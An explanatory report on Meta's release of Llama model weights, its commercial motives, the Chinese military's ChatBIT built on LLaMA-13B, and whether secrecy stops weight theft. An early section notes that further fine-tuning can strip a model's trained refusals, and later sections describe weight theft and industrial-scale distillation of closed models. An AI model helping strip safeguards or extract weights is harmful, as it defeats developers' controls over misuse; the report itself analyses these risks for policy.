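# Meta's commercial interest in open-weight AI and the Chinese military's use of Llama

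## What Llama is and what happened

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the first in February 2023. That summer Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chief executive and controlling shareholder, decided to let almost anyone download the next version for free, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly sold access to models that stayed on computers under their control. In July 2024 Zuckerberg responded to the worry that free American models would help China by saying that closing them would make no difference, because China would steal them (the "theft argument").

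In November 2024 the news agency Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, each published an account of Chinese military work with Llama. Both described ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military intelligence. Its makers included researchers at the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Meta replied that its terms forbade any such use. The company has since released another generation of Llama, switched to models that outsiders cannot download, and then begun to release some weights again.

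### What a download hands over

Most of a language model is a long list of numbers. In training, engineers feed the model text and have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right token more likely. After about a trillion tokens, the model can write grammatically, state many facts and solve some problems. The finished numbers are the model's weights. People also call them parameters, usually when counting them.

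In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) described Meta's first four Llama models, which had between 7 and 65 billion parameters. LLaMA-13B matters most to the Chinese military's use of Llama because ChatBIT was based on it. It has 13 billion parameters in 40 layers, and Meta trained it on a trillion tokens of publicly available text, about two thirds of it from a general crawl of English web pages.

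Producing a model's weights takes far more computing power than using them. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 2,048 high-end graphics processors for about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. The smaller LLaMA-13B runs on a single processor. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. It was also a good model by the standards of early 2023. Touvron and colleagues found that it beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks.

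A developer can let outsiders use a model without giving them its weights. They send requests over the internet, usually for a fee, through an API, an interface to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, close an account, or withdraw the model. A model that outsiders can reach only through an API or the developer's own products is a closed model. With an open-weight model such as Llama, outsiders can download the weights, usually under a licence, and run the model on their own machines, so nobody at Meta sees their requests. A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly distinguished models behind strict access controls from models that anyone can modify for purposes their makers never intended.

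An open-weight model can also be available through an API. Meta (2023) launched Llama 2 on Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services when it released the weights, which suited customers who did not want to run the model themselves. For military use, it matters only whether the weights can be downloaded.

Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The model keeps its general command of language and picks up the vocabulary and facts of one field. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented ease of fine-tuning as one of the attractions of small models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) further reduces the computing resources needed, and the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* reported that Chinese researchers used it on Llama. LoRA leaves a large matrix of weights,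 W, unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the model computes with W + BA. Many of the matrices in LLaMA-13B measure 5,120 by 5,120, so each holds about 26 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, only 81,920 numbers need training, about 0.3 percent of the number in W.

Fine-tuning can also remove a developer's safeguards. Companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, but this behavior is encoded in the weights, so further training can undo it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI listed the removal of safeguards as a substantial security risk. Llama 2 users could skip this step because Meta also released the weights of the underlying pretrained model. Meta's account of its safety testing concerned the versions it had fine-tuned for conversation.

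An API is not a perfect barrier either, because a customer can lie about who they are, or collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them. Training a model this way is called distillation, and the model that supplies the answers is usually the stronger one. The technique is ordinary, and Meta has used it on its own products. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company trained its small Muse Glimmer models on the outputs of the larger, proprietary Muse Spark. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities but not its weights.

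### Why Meta cannot take a model back

Meta learned early how little control it has over a file once it is released. In November 2022 it put online a chatbot called Galactica, trained on scientific texts, and scientists were appalled to see it cite papers that did not exist. Meta shut the demonstration down after three days, which it could do because it was running the demonstration as a service.

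Three months later, the company was more careful with LLaMA. It offered the models to researchers under a noncommercial licence and considered applicants case by case. The full model leaked anyway. According to Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, the weights spread within weeks across the message board 4chan and various AI communities, and Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later compared the attempt at containment to Swiss cheese. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to complain about the release and the misuse it might lead to.

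A takedown request can remove Llama's weights from a website but not the copies people have already saved, and a single saved copy is enough to spread them again. The weights do not expire, and they run without a connection to Meta. Releasing a newer Llama does not replace the older copies, so a model from February 2023 could still appear in Chinese military research published in 2024. Goldman reported that by November 2024 users had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times.

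Meta's licence still applies after a model is released, and its acceptable use policy prohibits military use. But a licence relies on lawsuits and the fear of them to restrain users, and Pomfret and Pang (2024) noted in the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that Meta has few ways to enforce its terms once a model is public.

### The quarrel over "open source"

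Meta has called Llama "open source" since Llama 2. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, has objected for almost as long. Under its definition, a software licence may not discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or restrict the fields in which people use the software (point 6).

In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative found that the Llama 2 licence failed both. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, a clause that Goldman took to be aimed mainly at Meta's big competitors. The acceptable use policy also rules out whole fields, including warfare, espionage and critical infrastructure. The Initiative objected to Meta calling the licence open source, not to its wish to hold back rivals. In a later statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it complained that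 the Llama 3 licences kept all the old restrictions and also excluded people in the European Union. Other critics object that Meta has not published the training data.

Clegg replied, according to Goldman, that the critics reminded him of people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music. He argued that only a handful of scientific, low-performing models would meet a strict definition, and that nobody owns the words "open source". These are arguments against applying the definition to AI models, but they don't show that Llama meets it, and Llama plainly does not, based on the text of its licence. Google and Microsoft had by then switched to "open weights", which is a more exact description.

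The dispute over whether Llama is open source bears on the PLA because the ban on military use is one of the clauses that keep Llama from qualifying. The Open Source Initiative rejects all such bans because nobody can foresee what software will turn out to be good for. It cites the Linux kernel, which now runs in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. If Llama's licence had met the Initiative's standard, the PLA would have had permission to use the model. Meta has since released one small model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). That licence contains no list of forbidden uses.

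### The events in order

- 24 February 2023: Meta announces LLaMA for approved researchers, and the weights leak within weeks.
- 18 July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2, weights included, free for research and commercial use.
- 23 July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg publishes a letter that contains both his business case for openness and the theft argument.
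- November 2024: Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation report on PLA-linked use of Llama.
- April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4, again with open weights.
- 8 April 2026: Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its earlier strategy.
- 10 August 2026: Meta releases the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a home computer.
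- 12 October 2026: Meta announces two closed models in *Muse Wonder* (2026), and calls them its most capable yet.
- 15 October 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark Open, the open-weight edition of Muse Spark 1.2, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explained.

The first reports confused two models with 13 billion parameters each, LLaMA-13B from February 2023 and Llama 2 13B from July 2023. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT used "Llama 2 13B" and that Meta had released it in February 2023, which cannot both be right. The Jamestown Foundation also confused the two, though the paper it cited for the model's size and training is the LLaMA paper of February 2023. The difference matters for judging Meta because the company offered LLaMA-13B only to researchers it had approved and then lost control of it, whereas it deliberately released Llama 2 13B to the public.

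Meta also changed its mind about open weights. In July 2025, after Llama 4 and before the first closed model, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". According to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, his reason was the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In August 2026 he published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open-weight models. He had argued in 2024 that China would steal whatever American companies kept closed. Now, Nolan reported, he presented openness as the way to challenge Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose own open-weight models had come uncomfortably close to the best American ones.

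This record raises two questions. The first is whether Meta's claims about China are correct. That depends on how hard it is to steal a closed model's weights, what the Chinese researchers actually gained from Llama, and whether they could have got it elsewhere. The second is how closely the claims follow Meta's business interest. The evidence for that is what the company stood to gain from giving models away and whether its arguments changed when its commercial position did. The answers may well differ, since proof that free release suited Meta would not by itself weaken its argument about theft.

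## How giving away model weights serves Meta's business

Zuckerberg made most of the commercial case himself in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, the letter he published alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that open models are good for developers, for Meta and for the world. He made the theft argument in the part about the world. In the part about Meta, which is only a few paragraphs long, he writes more frankly about self-interest than most chief executives do in their letters, and he does not mention China.

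### The business case in the July 2024 letter

The business case for giving away model weights starts with Meta's dependence on Apple. People mostly use Facebook and Instagram on phones, and on an iPhone Meta can offer only what Apple permits. Zuckerberg complained about the fees Apple takes from developers, rules he considered arbitrary, and features Apple had kept Meta from shipping. He called this one of his formative experiences. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Meta's finance chief estimated in February 2022 that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year. In its annual report for 2024, Meta still warned investors that Apple's changes held down the budgets advertisers would commit.

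Zuckerberg did not want to end up in the same position with AI. If OpenAI or Google owned the best models and Meta had to use them through an API, the owner could raise the price, forbid products that competed with its own, or cut Meta off. That is a good reason for Meta to train its own model, but it doesn't explain giving the model away, since keeping Llama private would make Meta just as independent of OpenAI.

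Zuckerberg argued that a model only one company uses will fall behind. He compared closed models to Unix, an operating system that the big computer companies each developed in their own closed version. Linux, which anyone could copy and change, eventually overtook them. He wanted Llama to become the industry standard in the same way, so that other companies would write tools and tune their chips for it, and Meta could use the results. An early example, which Meta neither planned nor paid for, was llama.cpp, free software that could run the smaller models on a laptop. The programmer Georgi Gerganov published it in March 2023, about a week after the LLaMA weights leaked. It stored each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen, so a model took up roughly a quarter of the memory.

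Zuckerberg cited the Open Compute Project, which Meta founded in 2011 to publish its designs for servers and data centres, as evidence that openness saves money. He wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars because suppliers standardised on those designs. When other companies order the same server, the manufacturer makes more of them and the price falls for Meta too. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he applied this reasoning to AI. He said Meta might spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, or a hundred billion, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to do the work 10 percent more efficiently.

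Both comparisons are a bit loose. Linux contributors change Linux itself, whereas outsiders can improve the software and chips around Llama and fine-tune their own copies. Nobody has a practical way to merge thousands of those copies into the next Llama, and Meta paid to train each generation. The server savings also came partly from manufacturing in volume, which has no equivalent for a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Still, cheaper ways of running a model are worth a lot to Meta because its computing bill is so large. The company recorded $11.34 billion of depreciation on servers and network equipment in 2024, up from $5.29 billion in 2022, though not all of that equipment runs AI.

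Zuckerberg also argued that releasing Llama would give competitors little technical advantage, because he expected AI development to stay so competitive that no single model would put its owner far ahead. He added that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so giving Llama away doesn't reduce Meta's income. Most leading labs, by contrast, keep their models private because rivals could otherwise copy them, fine-tune them or turn the core technology into a commodity (Fortune, 2025).

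### Why cheap models help a company that sells advertising

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. The classic case in computing is Microsoft, which sold the operating system while dozens of manufacturers competed to make the PCs that ran it. Each fall in the price of a PC brought Microsoft more customers. In 2002 Joel Spolsky, a programmer who wrote about the software business, drew the general lesson that smart companies try to turn the complements of their products into commodities.

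Meta sells advertising, which brought in 97.6 percent of its revenue in 2024 ($160.6 billion of $164.5 billion). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small shop would pay up to $110 for a video advertisement on Instagram. Meta charges $100 to show it, and an AI company charges $20 to generate the video. The total is $120, so the shop doesn't buy. If competition pushes the price of generating the video down to $2, the total falls to $102, the shop buys, and Meta earns $100 it would not otherwise have had. The AI company earns $18 less from every customer it already had. Cheap models also help Meta by letting people make more things to post on Facebook and letting small businesses afford chatbots that answer their customers on WhatsApp.

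Releasing Llama's weights lowers the price that everyone else pays to use it, while Meta can use it cheaply either way. Any company with suitable computers can then offer the model without having to recover the cost of training it, so competition drives the price towards the cost of running it. Zuckerberg claimed in the letter that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 on their own machines for about half the cost of using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. A rival that makes its money by selling access has to cut its prices or keep its model clearly better. This also suits Meta because OpenAI's income helps to pay for ChatGPT, which competes with Facebook and Instagram for people's time. The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, judged in August 2026 that openness may still make more business sense for Meta than for its rivals.

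The argument has some gaps. Cheap models also help Meta's advertising competitors, such as Google and TikTok, although Llama's licence requires the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission to use it. Meta also benefits from cheap models no matter who releases them. By 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers were giving away strong models, so prices would have stayed low without Meta's help. However, Chinese releases could not make Meta's own designs the industry standard.

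### An illustrative ledger

The gains and losses fit into one inequality. Releasing a model's weights pays for Meta when

E + R > S + L + M

The benefits to Meta are E, the ecosystem savings it gets when outsiders improve tools it also uses, and R, the value of weaker rivals. The costs are S, the lost sales of access; L, the cost of giving up a technical lead; and M, the part of the cost of misuse that falls on Meta.

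The table gives two worked examples of this, in millions of dollars a year. All the numbers are invented, because Meta has published no such estimates.

| | Meta does not sell access | Meta sells access |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem savings (E) | 600 | 600 |
| Weaker rivals (R) | 500 | 500 |
| Lost sales of access (S) | 0 | 900 |
| Lost lead (L) | 400 | 400 |
| Cost of misuse (M) | 50 | 50 |
| Net gain from release | +650 | −250 |

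Only S differs between the columns. When Meta has no access to sell, it loses no sales by releasing the model and comes out 650 ahead. When it has customers who would pay 900 for access but would leave if they could download the same model, release becomes a loss. With these numbers, Meta loses money by releasing the model if S is above 650. In practice, some other entries would probably change too. For example, a technical lead is worth more to a company that can charge for it.

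S also depends on which model Meta gives away. Few customers would stop paying for its best model because they could download a small or old one. So a company that sells access still has reason to release its weaker models, but the ledger implies that it will keep the strongest ones closed for as long as people will pay for them. Meta began charging for access to its Muse models in 2026, so this prediction is testable.

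The misuse entry is the one most relevant to the Chinese military's use of Llama. If an army uses a free model to analyse intelligence, the harm falls mostly on its opponents. Meta suffers only if the story brings bad press, hostile hearings in Congress or new laws. Suppose the harm to others came to 800 in the first column. Meta would still be 650 ahead, but the total for everyone would be a loss of 150. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that follows its own interest has no reason to give it full weight, even if its managers are honest and well informed. Nobody has measured the real figure for Llama, and it could be close to zero if the PLA could have used another model just as easily.

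### What Llama earns

Meta made some money from access to Llama, even while Zuckerberg was writing that this was not its business model. In July 2023, shortly after releasing Llama 2, he told investors that cloud companies reselling the model should give Meta a share of the revenue, though he did not expect much from this in the near term. Evidence of such deals emerged in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit in which book authors accuse the company of training Llama on pirated copies of their work. According to The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*, a filing unredacted on 19 March 2025 described agreements under which Meta takes a percentage of what hosting companies earn from Llama.

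The filing did not name the companies that pay. Meta's public list of hosting partners includes the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with Nvidia, Databricks, Groq, Dell and Snowflake, but a listed company may not share revenue. Under the agreements, Meta earns nothing from developers who run the model themselves.

Meta's accounts put a rough upper limit on the payments from hosts. In 2025 its apps earned $2.58 billion from sources other than advertising, or 1.3 percent of the company's total revenue of $201.0 billion, according to the copy of its revenue note on EdgarTools (2026), a website that republishes company filings. The note does not list Llama separately, and the $2.58 billion includes other income, such as the fees businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp. If it also includes the payments from hosts, Llama's share of total revenue must be smaller than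 1.3 percent. Zuckerberg's description of the business was therefore accurate for practical purposes.

In 2024, Meta predicted that its generative AI products would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion by 2035, according to *Meta forecasted it would make $1.4T in revenue from generative AI* (2025). Meta had asked the court to keep its figures on generative AI secret. Judge Vince Chhabria let it hide the names of its partners but refused to seal its spending or revenue estimates, in Chhabria (2025), *Order on Sealing Requests*. The figures came out the next day.

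If those are annual figures, even the low estimate for 2035 is more than twice Meta's total revenue in 2025. Revenue would have to grow by 65 to 93 percent a year for ten years to get from the 2025 forecast to the 2035 one. The court documents do not define a "generative AI product", so the figures can't be read as a forecast for Llama. The category might include Meta's own assistant, its smart glasses, or advertisements that its AI tools help to make. Most of the $2 billion to $3 billion forecast for 2025 was probably not for access to models, since Meta's apps took in only $2.58 billion from all sources other than advertising that year.

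The authors' lawyers had a reason to publicise large revenue forecasts, because American courts consider whether a use of copyrighted work is commercial when they decide whether it is fair. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025) raised the question of whether the forecasts should affect that analysis. But the estimates came from Meta. Someone at the company was planning for AI to outgrow its entire existing business in the same year that Zuckerberg wrote his letter. The plan is consistent with the letter, because Meta could earn the money through advertising and still give models away, but it means the company had a great deal to gain by changing its mind about selling access. The cost of building data centres has since added to the pressure to charge for its models. Meta reported long-term debt of $58.74 billion at the end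 of 2025, about twice as much as a year earlier.

### Revenue from advertisers based in China

Meta also has a commercial interest in China unrelated to Llama. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to buyers abroad. Meta sells much of this advertising through what it calls a small number of resellers. Its annual report for 2024 breaks down revenue by its customers' addresses, so the figures below cover what companies in China pay Meta, wherever people see the ads.

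| Year | Total revenue | Revenue from customers in China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $116.6 billion | $7.40 billion | 6.3% |
| 2023 | $134.9 billion | $13.69 billion | 10.1% |
| 2024 | $164.5 billion | $18.35 billion | 11.2% |
| 2025 | $201.0 billion | not given in the revenue note | – |

The widely quoted figure of $18 billion for 2024 is therefore right. Customers in China provided nearly a quarter of Meta's revenue growth between 2022 and 2024. For 2025, the revenue note gives only a total for Asia-Pacific, which rose from $45.0 billion to $53.8 billion. If China had kept its 2024 share of that region, it would have provided about $22 billion. This estimate is weak because China's share had jumped from 27 to 41 percent in two years, and because in 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods and ended duty-free entry for small parcels, which gave Chinese online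 shops less reason to advertise to Americans.

In its 2024 report, Meta warned investors that the Chinese or American government could reduce or eliminate this revenue because of the trade dispute or content in Hong Kong. That risk gives Meta's executives a reason not to provoke either government.

Some evidence suggests that the money has influenced how Meta treats Chinese advertisers. In *Meta allegedly decides to accept high levels of fraudulent Chinese ads*, Horwitz and Tham (2025) reported on internal documents they had reviewed for Reuters. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of its Chinese advertising revenue, more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to Pixel Envy's summary of their investigation, *Meta Tolerates Rampant Ad Fraud From China to Safeguard Billions in Revenue*. Rob Leathern, who ran Meta's business integrity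 work until 2019, called the findings disappointing (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*).

The evidence doesn't support the idea that Meta gave China a model to protect this advertising revenue. Chinese companies buy advertising from Meta to reach foreign shoppers, and they could have done so just as well if Llama had stayed closed. Meta also had less of this revenue to protect when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. The latest full-year figure for China was then $7.40 billion, less than half of what it later became. Zuckerberg's public statements about China, from the theft argument to his 2026 essay, were also unlikely to win favour in Beijing.

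Advertising revenue could more plausibly explain what Meta avoids saying or supporting. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg opposed restricting American access to foreign open models (Fortune, 2026) and asked Washington to remove the hurdles facing American ones. The strongest foreign open models are Chinese, so a company worried about its Chinese advertisers might well take this position, as might one that feared a law against Chinese open-weight models would soon apply to its own. The public evidence doesn't distinguish between these motives.

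### Motive and truth

Zuckerberg could be right about theft even though the argument benefits Meta. That benefit might explain why he makes the argument, but people who reject it for that reason haven't shown what is wrong with it.

Meta's opponents have commercial interests too. When Llama 2 came out, Fortune (2023) cited a prediction by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that within a few years everyone would see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so this view suited its business as much as Zuckerberg's view suited Meta's. Almost everyone in the industry has a commercial interest in the question, so that interest alone is not enough reason to dismiss an argument.

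A company's motive matters when outsiders have to take its word for something. Meta knows more than anyone else about its own safety tests and any reports of misuse it has received, and it has an interest in presenting them favorably. Zuckerberg could also choose which points to include in his letter. A company is likely to describe the benefits of its strategy more carefully than the harm to other people.

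Meta and its researchers have given reasons for openness that do not depend on profit. In 2023 the company said that outside developers would stress-test its models and that its own teams could learn from them and fix vulnerabilities. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a few companies would end up controlling the technology if campaigns against open AI succeeded. Zuckerberg made the same point about concentrated power in the July 2024 letter and again in August 2026. The safety argument fits ordinary software better than AI models. A developer who finds a flaw in Linux can submit a fix that reaches most users, but people who already have a flawed copy of Llama can keep using it unchanged.

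These convictions may be sincere, and Zuckerberg has the power to act on them. He controls a majority of the shareholder votes, and Meta warns in its annual report that he may vote in his own interests, which will not always match those of other shareholders. He could therefore keep releasing models at a loss if he believed in it strongly enough. Meta's releases in 2023 and 2024 did not test that belief, because the company had almost no revenue from selling access to its models that it could lose.

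## The argument that Chinese theft makes secrecy pointless

The theft argument takes up one paragraph of Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter, where he wrote that closing American models "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". His reasoning, laid out in steps, goes like this:

1. China is very good at espionage.
2. A model's weights are small enough to fit on a thumb drive.
3. Most technology companies guard their weights too poorly to stop a determined thief.
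4. So China will obtain the leading American models even if their developers keep them closed.
5. Closing the models would, however, keep them from start-ups, universities and small businesses, and would slow American innovation.
6. So openness costs the United States little and gives it a better chance of staying ahead.

Critics answered within days. TIME quoted Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI, who said Zuckerberg admits that AI is easy to steal, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". This doesn't refute the argument, because if China were going to get every model anyway, nothing would be lost by giving one away. Miotti's objection works only if it is an exaggeration to say that China would get every model.

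Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took a different view in an essay published the same month. Chavez, a former vice-president for public policy at Google Cloud, compared Altman's view with Zuckerberg's and found that the two men disagree partly about a matter of fact. Altman thinks the United States and its allies can still protect AI systems from Chinese hackers, whereas Zuckerberg assumes the hackers have already broken in.

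### Whether a model fits on a thumb drive

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Shops were selling one-terabyte USB sticks by 2024, so Zuckerberg's claim that models fit on a thumb drive was literally true of this one. A thief could also send the 810-gigabyte file over a network in about 1.8 hours at a billion bits a second.

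Nobody needed to steal that model, because Meta was giving it away. The argument is about closed models, some of which were probably bigger. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND said the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, citing an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. A model with two trillion parameters would take up 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and need almost nine hours to transfer on the same connection. Carrying it out would require a portable hard drive instead of a thumb drive, so the larger size hardly changes Zuckerberg's point.

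RAND drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the size of the files. Its researchers expected frontier models to keep growing and thought this would make copying them easier to notice or prevent. If a developer let the machines that store its weights send out no more than one gigabyte a day, copying 810 gigabytes would take more than two years. A thief who compressed the weights to four bits each would still need almost seven months.

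A developer couldn't impose a limit that tight everywhere, because machines that serve millions of customers send out a lot of text. It also wouldn't stop an employee who can plug a drive into the right computer. Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights in full, so RAND suggested, as a partial remedy, that the company give them an interface that runs the model but resists copying.

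Copying the weights onto a thumb drive is therefore the easy part of stealing them. A thief also has to reach the weights first and then get away with them unnoticed, and how hard that is depends on the company's security.

### How well companies guard their weights

Plenty of evidence suggests that China is good at espionage. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching the networks of several American government agencies, including sensitive ones that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers reportedly used an AI tool called Artex, which can automate attacks on many organisations. If the officials are right, agencies with decades of experience in protecting secrets failed to keep these attackers out, and an AI company would probably not do better.

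The usual measure of company security is the set of five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that RAND proposed in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and specialists from US national security agencies, then defined each level by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
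| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

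The attacker that SL5 is meant to stop has a thousand times the budget of the one SL3 is meant to stop. RAND judged in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, companies would need to invest far more in security than they seemed likely to.

Labs' security was not much better a year later. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. Labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. These levels are Thiergart's personal estimate, since no lab publishes its own. Thiergart helps lead a task force that wants American labs to be able to reach SL5 within three years.

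In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that neither fully meets SL3 and that defending against a country as capable as China requires much more (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

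Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair complaint about the method. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had already described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could stop them. This is better evidence than the outside assessments, because Anthropic knows its own systems and had little to gain from making them sound weaker than they are.

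So Zuckerberg was probably right in 2024 that most companies could not stop a determined Chinese operation. The leading ones apparently still can't, but that doesn't mean China has taken their models.

### What thieves have taken so far

RAND counted one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was permanently leaked. The two were LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Neither leak involved a break-in. LLaMA leaked after Meta sent it to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer for the other leak.

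In 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an Anthropic API key and used it outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They reached models including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights, and Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

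Neither Mehta nor Faisal mentions a case in which China took a frontier model's weights from a developer's servers. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a competent spy agency would keep such a theft quiet and an embarrassed company might too. Still, without an example, getting from "China could steal the models" to "China will have them" requires a judgement about likelihood. ChatBIT isn't an example, since its makers used weights that were already in circulation.

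The best-documented theft of American AI secrets for Chinese companies was of chip and software designs. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022 while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into the notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account over about a year. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

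Thiergart cited the case without naming Ding and called the chip designs "classified", but they were commercial secrets, which companies usually protect less strictly than governments protect classified ones. The case supports Zuckerberg's view of company security, since one employee with ordinary tools took files for a year from a company that many people regard as a leader in the field. It offers less support for releasing Llama, because Ding took plans for chips and data centres, and Meta does not publish its equivalents when it releases a model's weights.

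Stolen designs and stolen weights are also useful for different things. Stolen weights are a finished model that needs only suitable computers to run, but it becomes outdated as better ones appear. A stolen training technique can be used in every later model, though the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cited an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a stolen idea that halved the computing power needed for training would be worth about eight months of the field's progress in methods.

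Such ideas are much harder to guard than weights. A limit on outgoing data can't stop an engineer from explaining a technique in conversation, and Thiergart pointed out that some of these secrets are only a couple of lines of code. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated the human routes, such as recruited insiders and careless conversations, as highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the techniques behind them. So releasing a model reveals part of its design and leaves the rest of the developer's secrets as easy to steal as before.

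Distillation is a third way for China to learn from closed models, and it requires only customer accounts, not a break-in. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). CyberScoop described a report in which Anthropic made similar allegations against seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

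Defenders of open weights emphasize Chinese theft. In *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative*, a paper for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton argued that China's experience of hacking makes it practically impossible to keep closed models secure indefinitely, "especially" from distillation. But distillation gives the copier only an imitation, and the developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them. Nobody can cut off a copier who has downloaded an open-weight model. The copier can generate as many answers as its own computers allow and can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which is more informative to train on than the finished text. The distillation campaigns are good evidence that closed models leak, but not that they leak as much as open ones.

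### How much delay secrecy buys

Even if Zuckerberg is right about the spies and the companies, release differs from theft in important ways. When Meta publishes a model, anyone in the world can get it that day. A theft may fail or take months, and a government that succeeds has good reason not to share the model.

A simple calculation shows what the delay could be worth. Suppose a closed model is useful for T months before something better replaces it. With probability p, a thief takes it at a random moment during that time. If no theft happens, the developer keeps the model from the thief for all T months. If one does, it comes halfway through on average, so the developer has kept the model back for T/2 months. The expected number of months of denial is

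(1 − p) × T + p × T/2 = T(1 − p/2)

For a model that is useful for six months and has an even chance of being stolen, this gives 4.5 months. If theft is certain, it still gives 3 months, while releasing the weights on the first day gives none.

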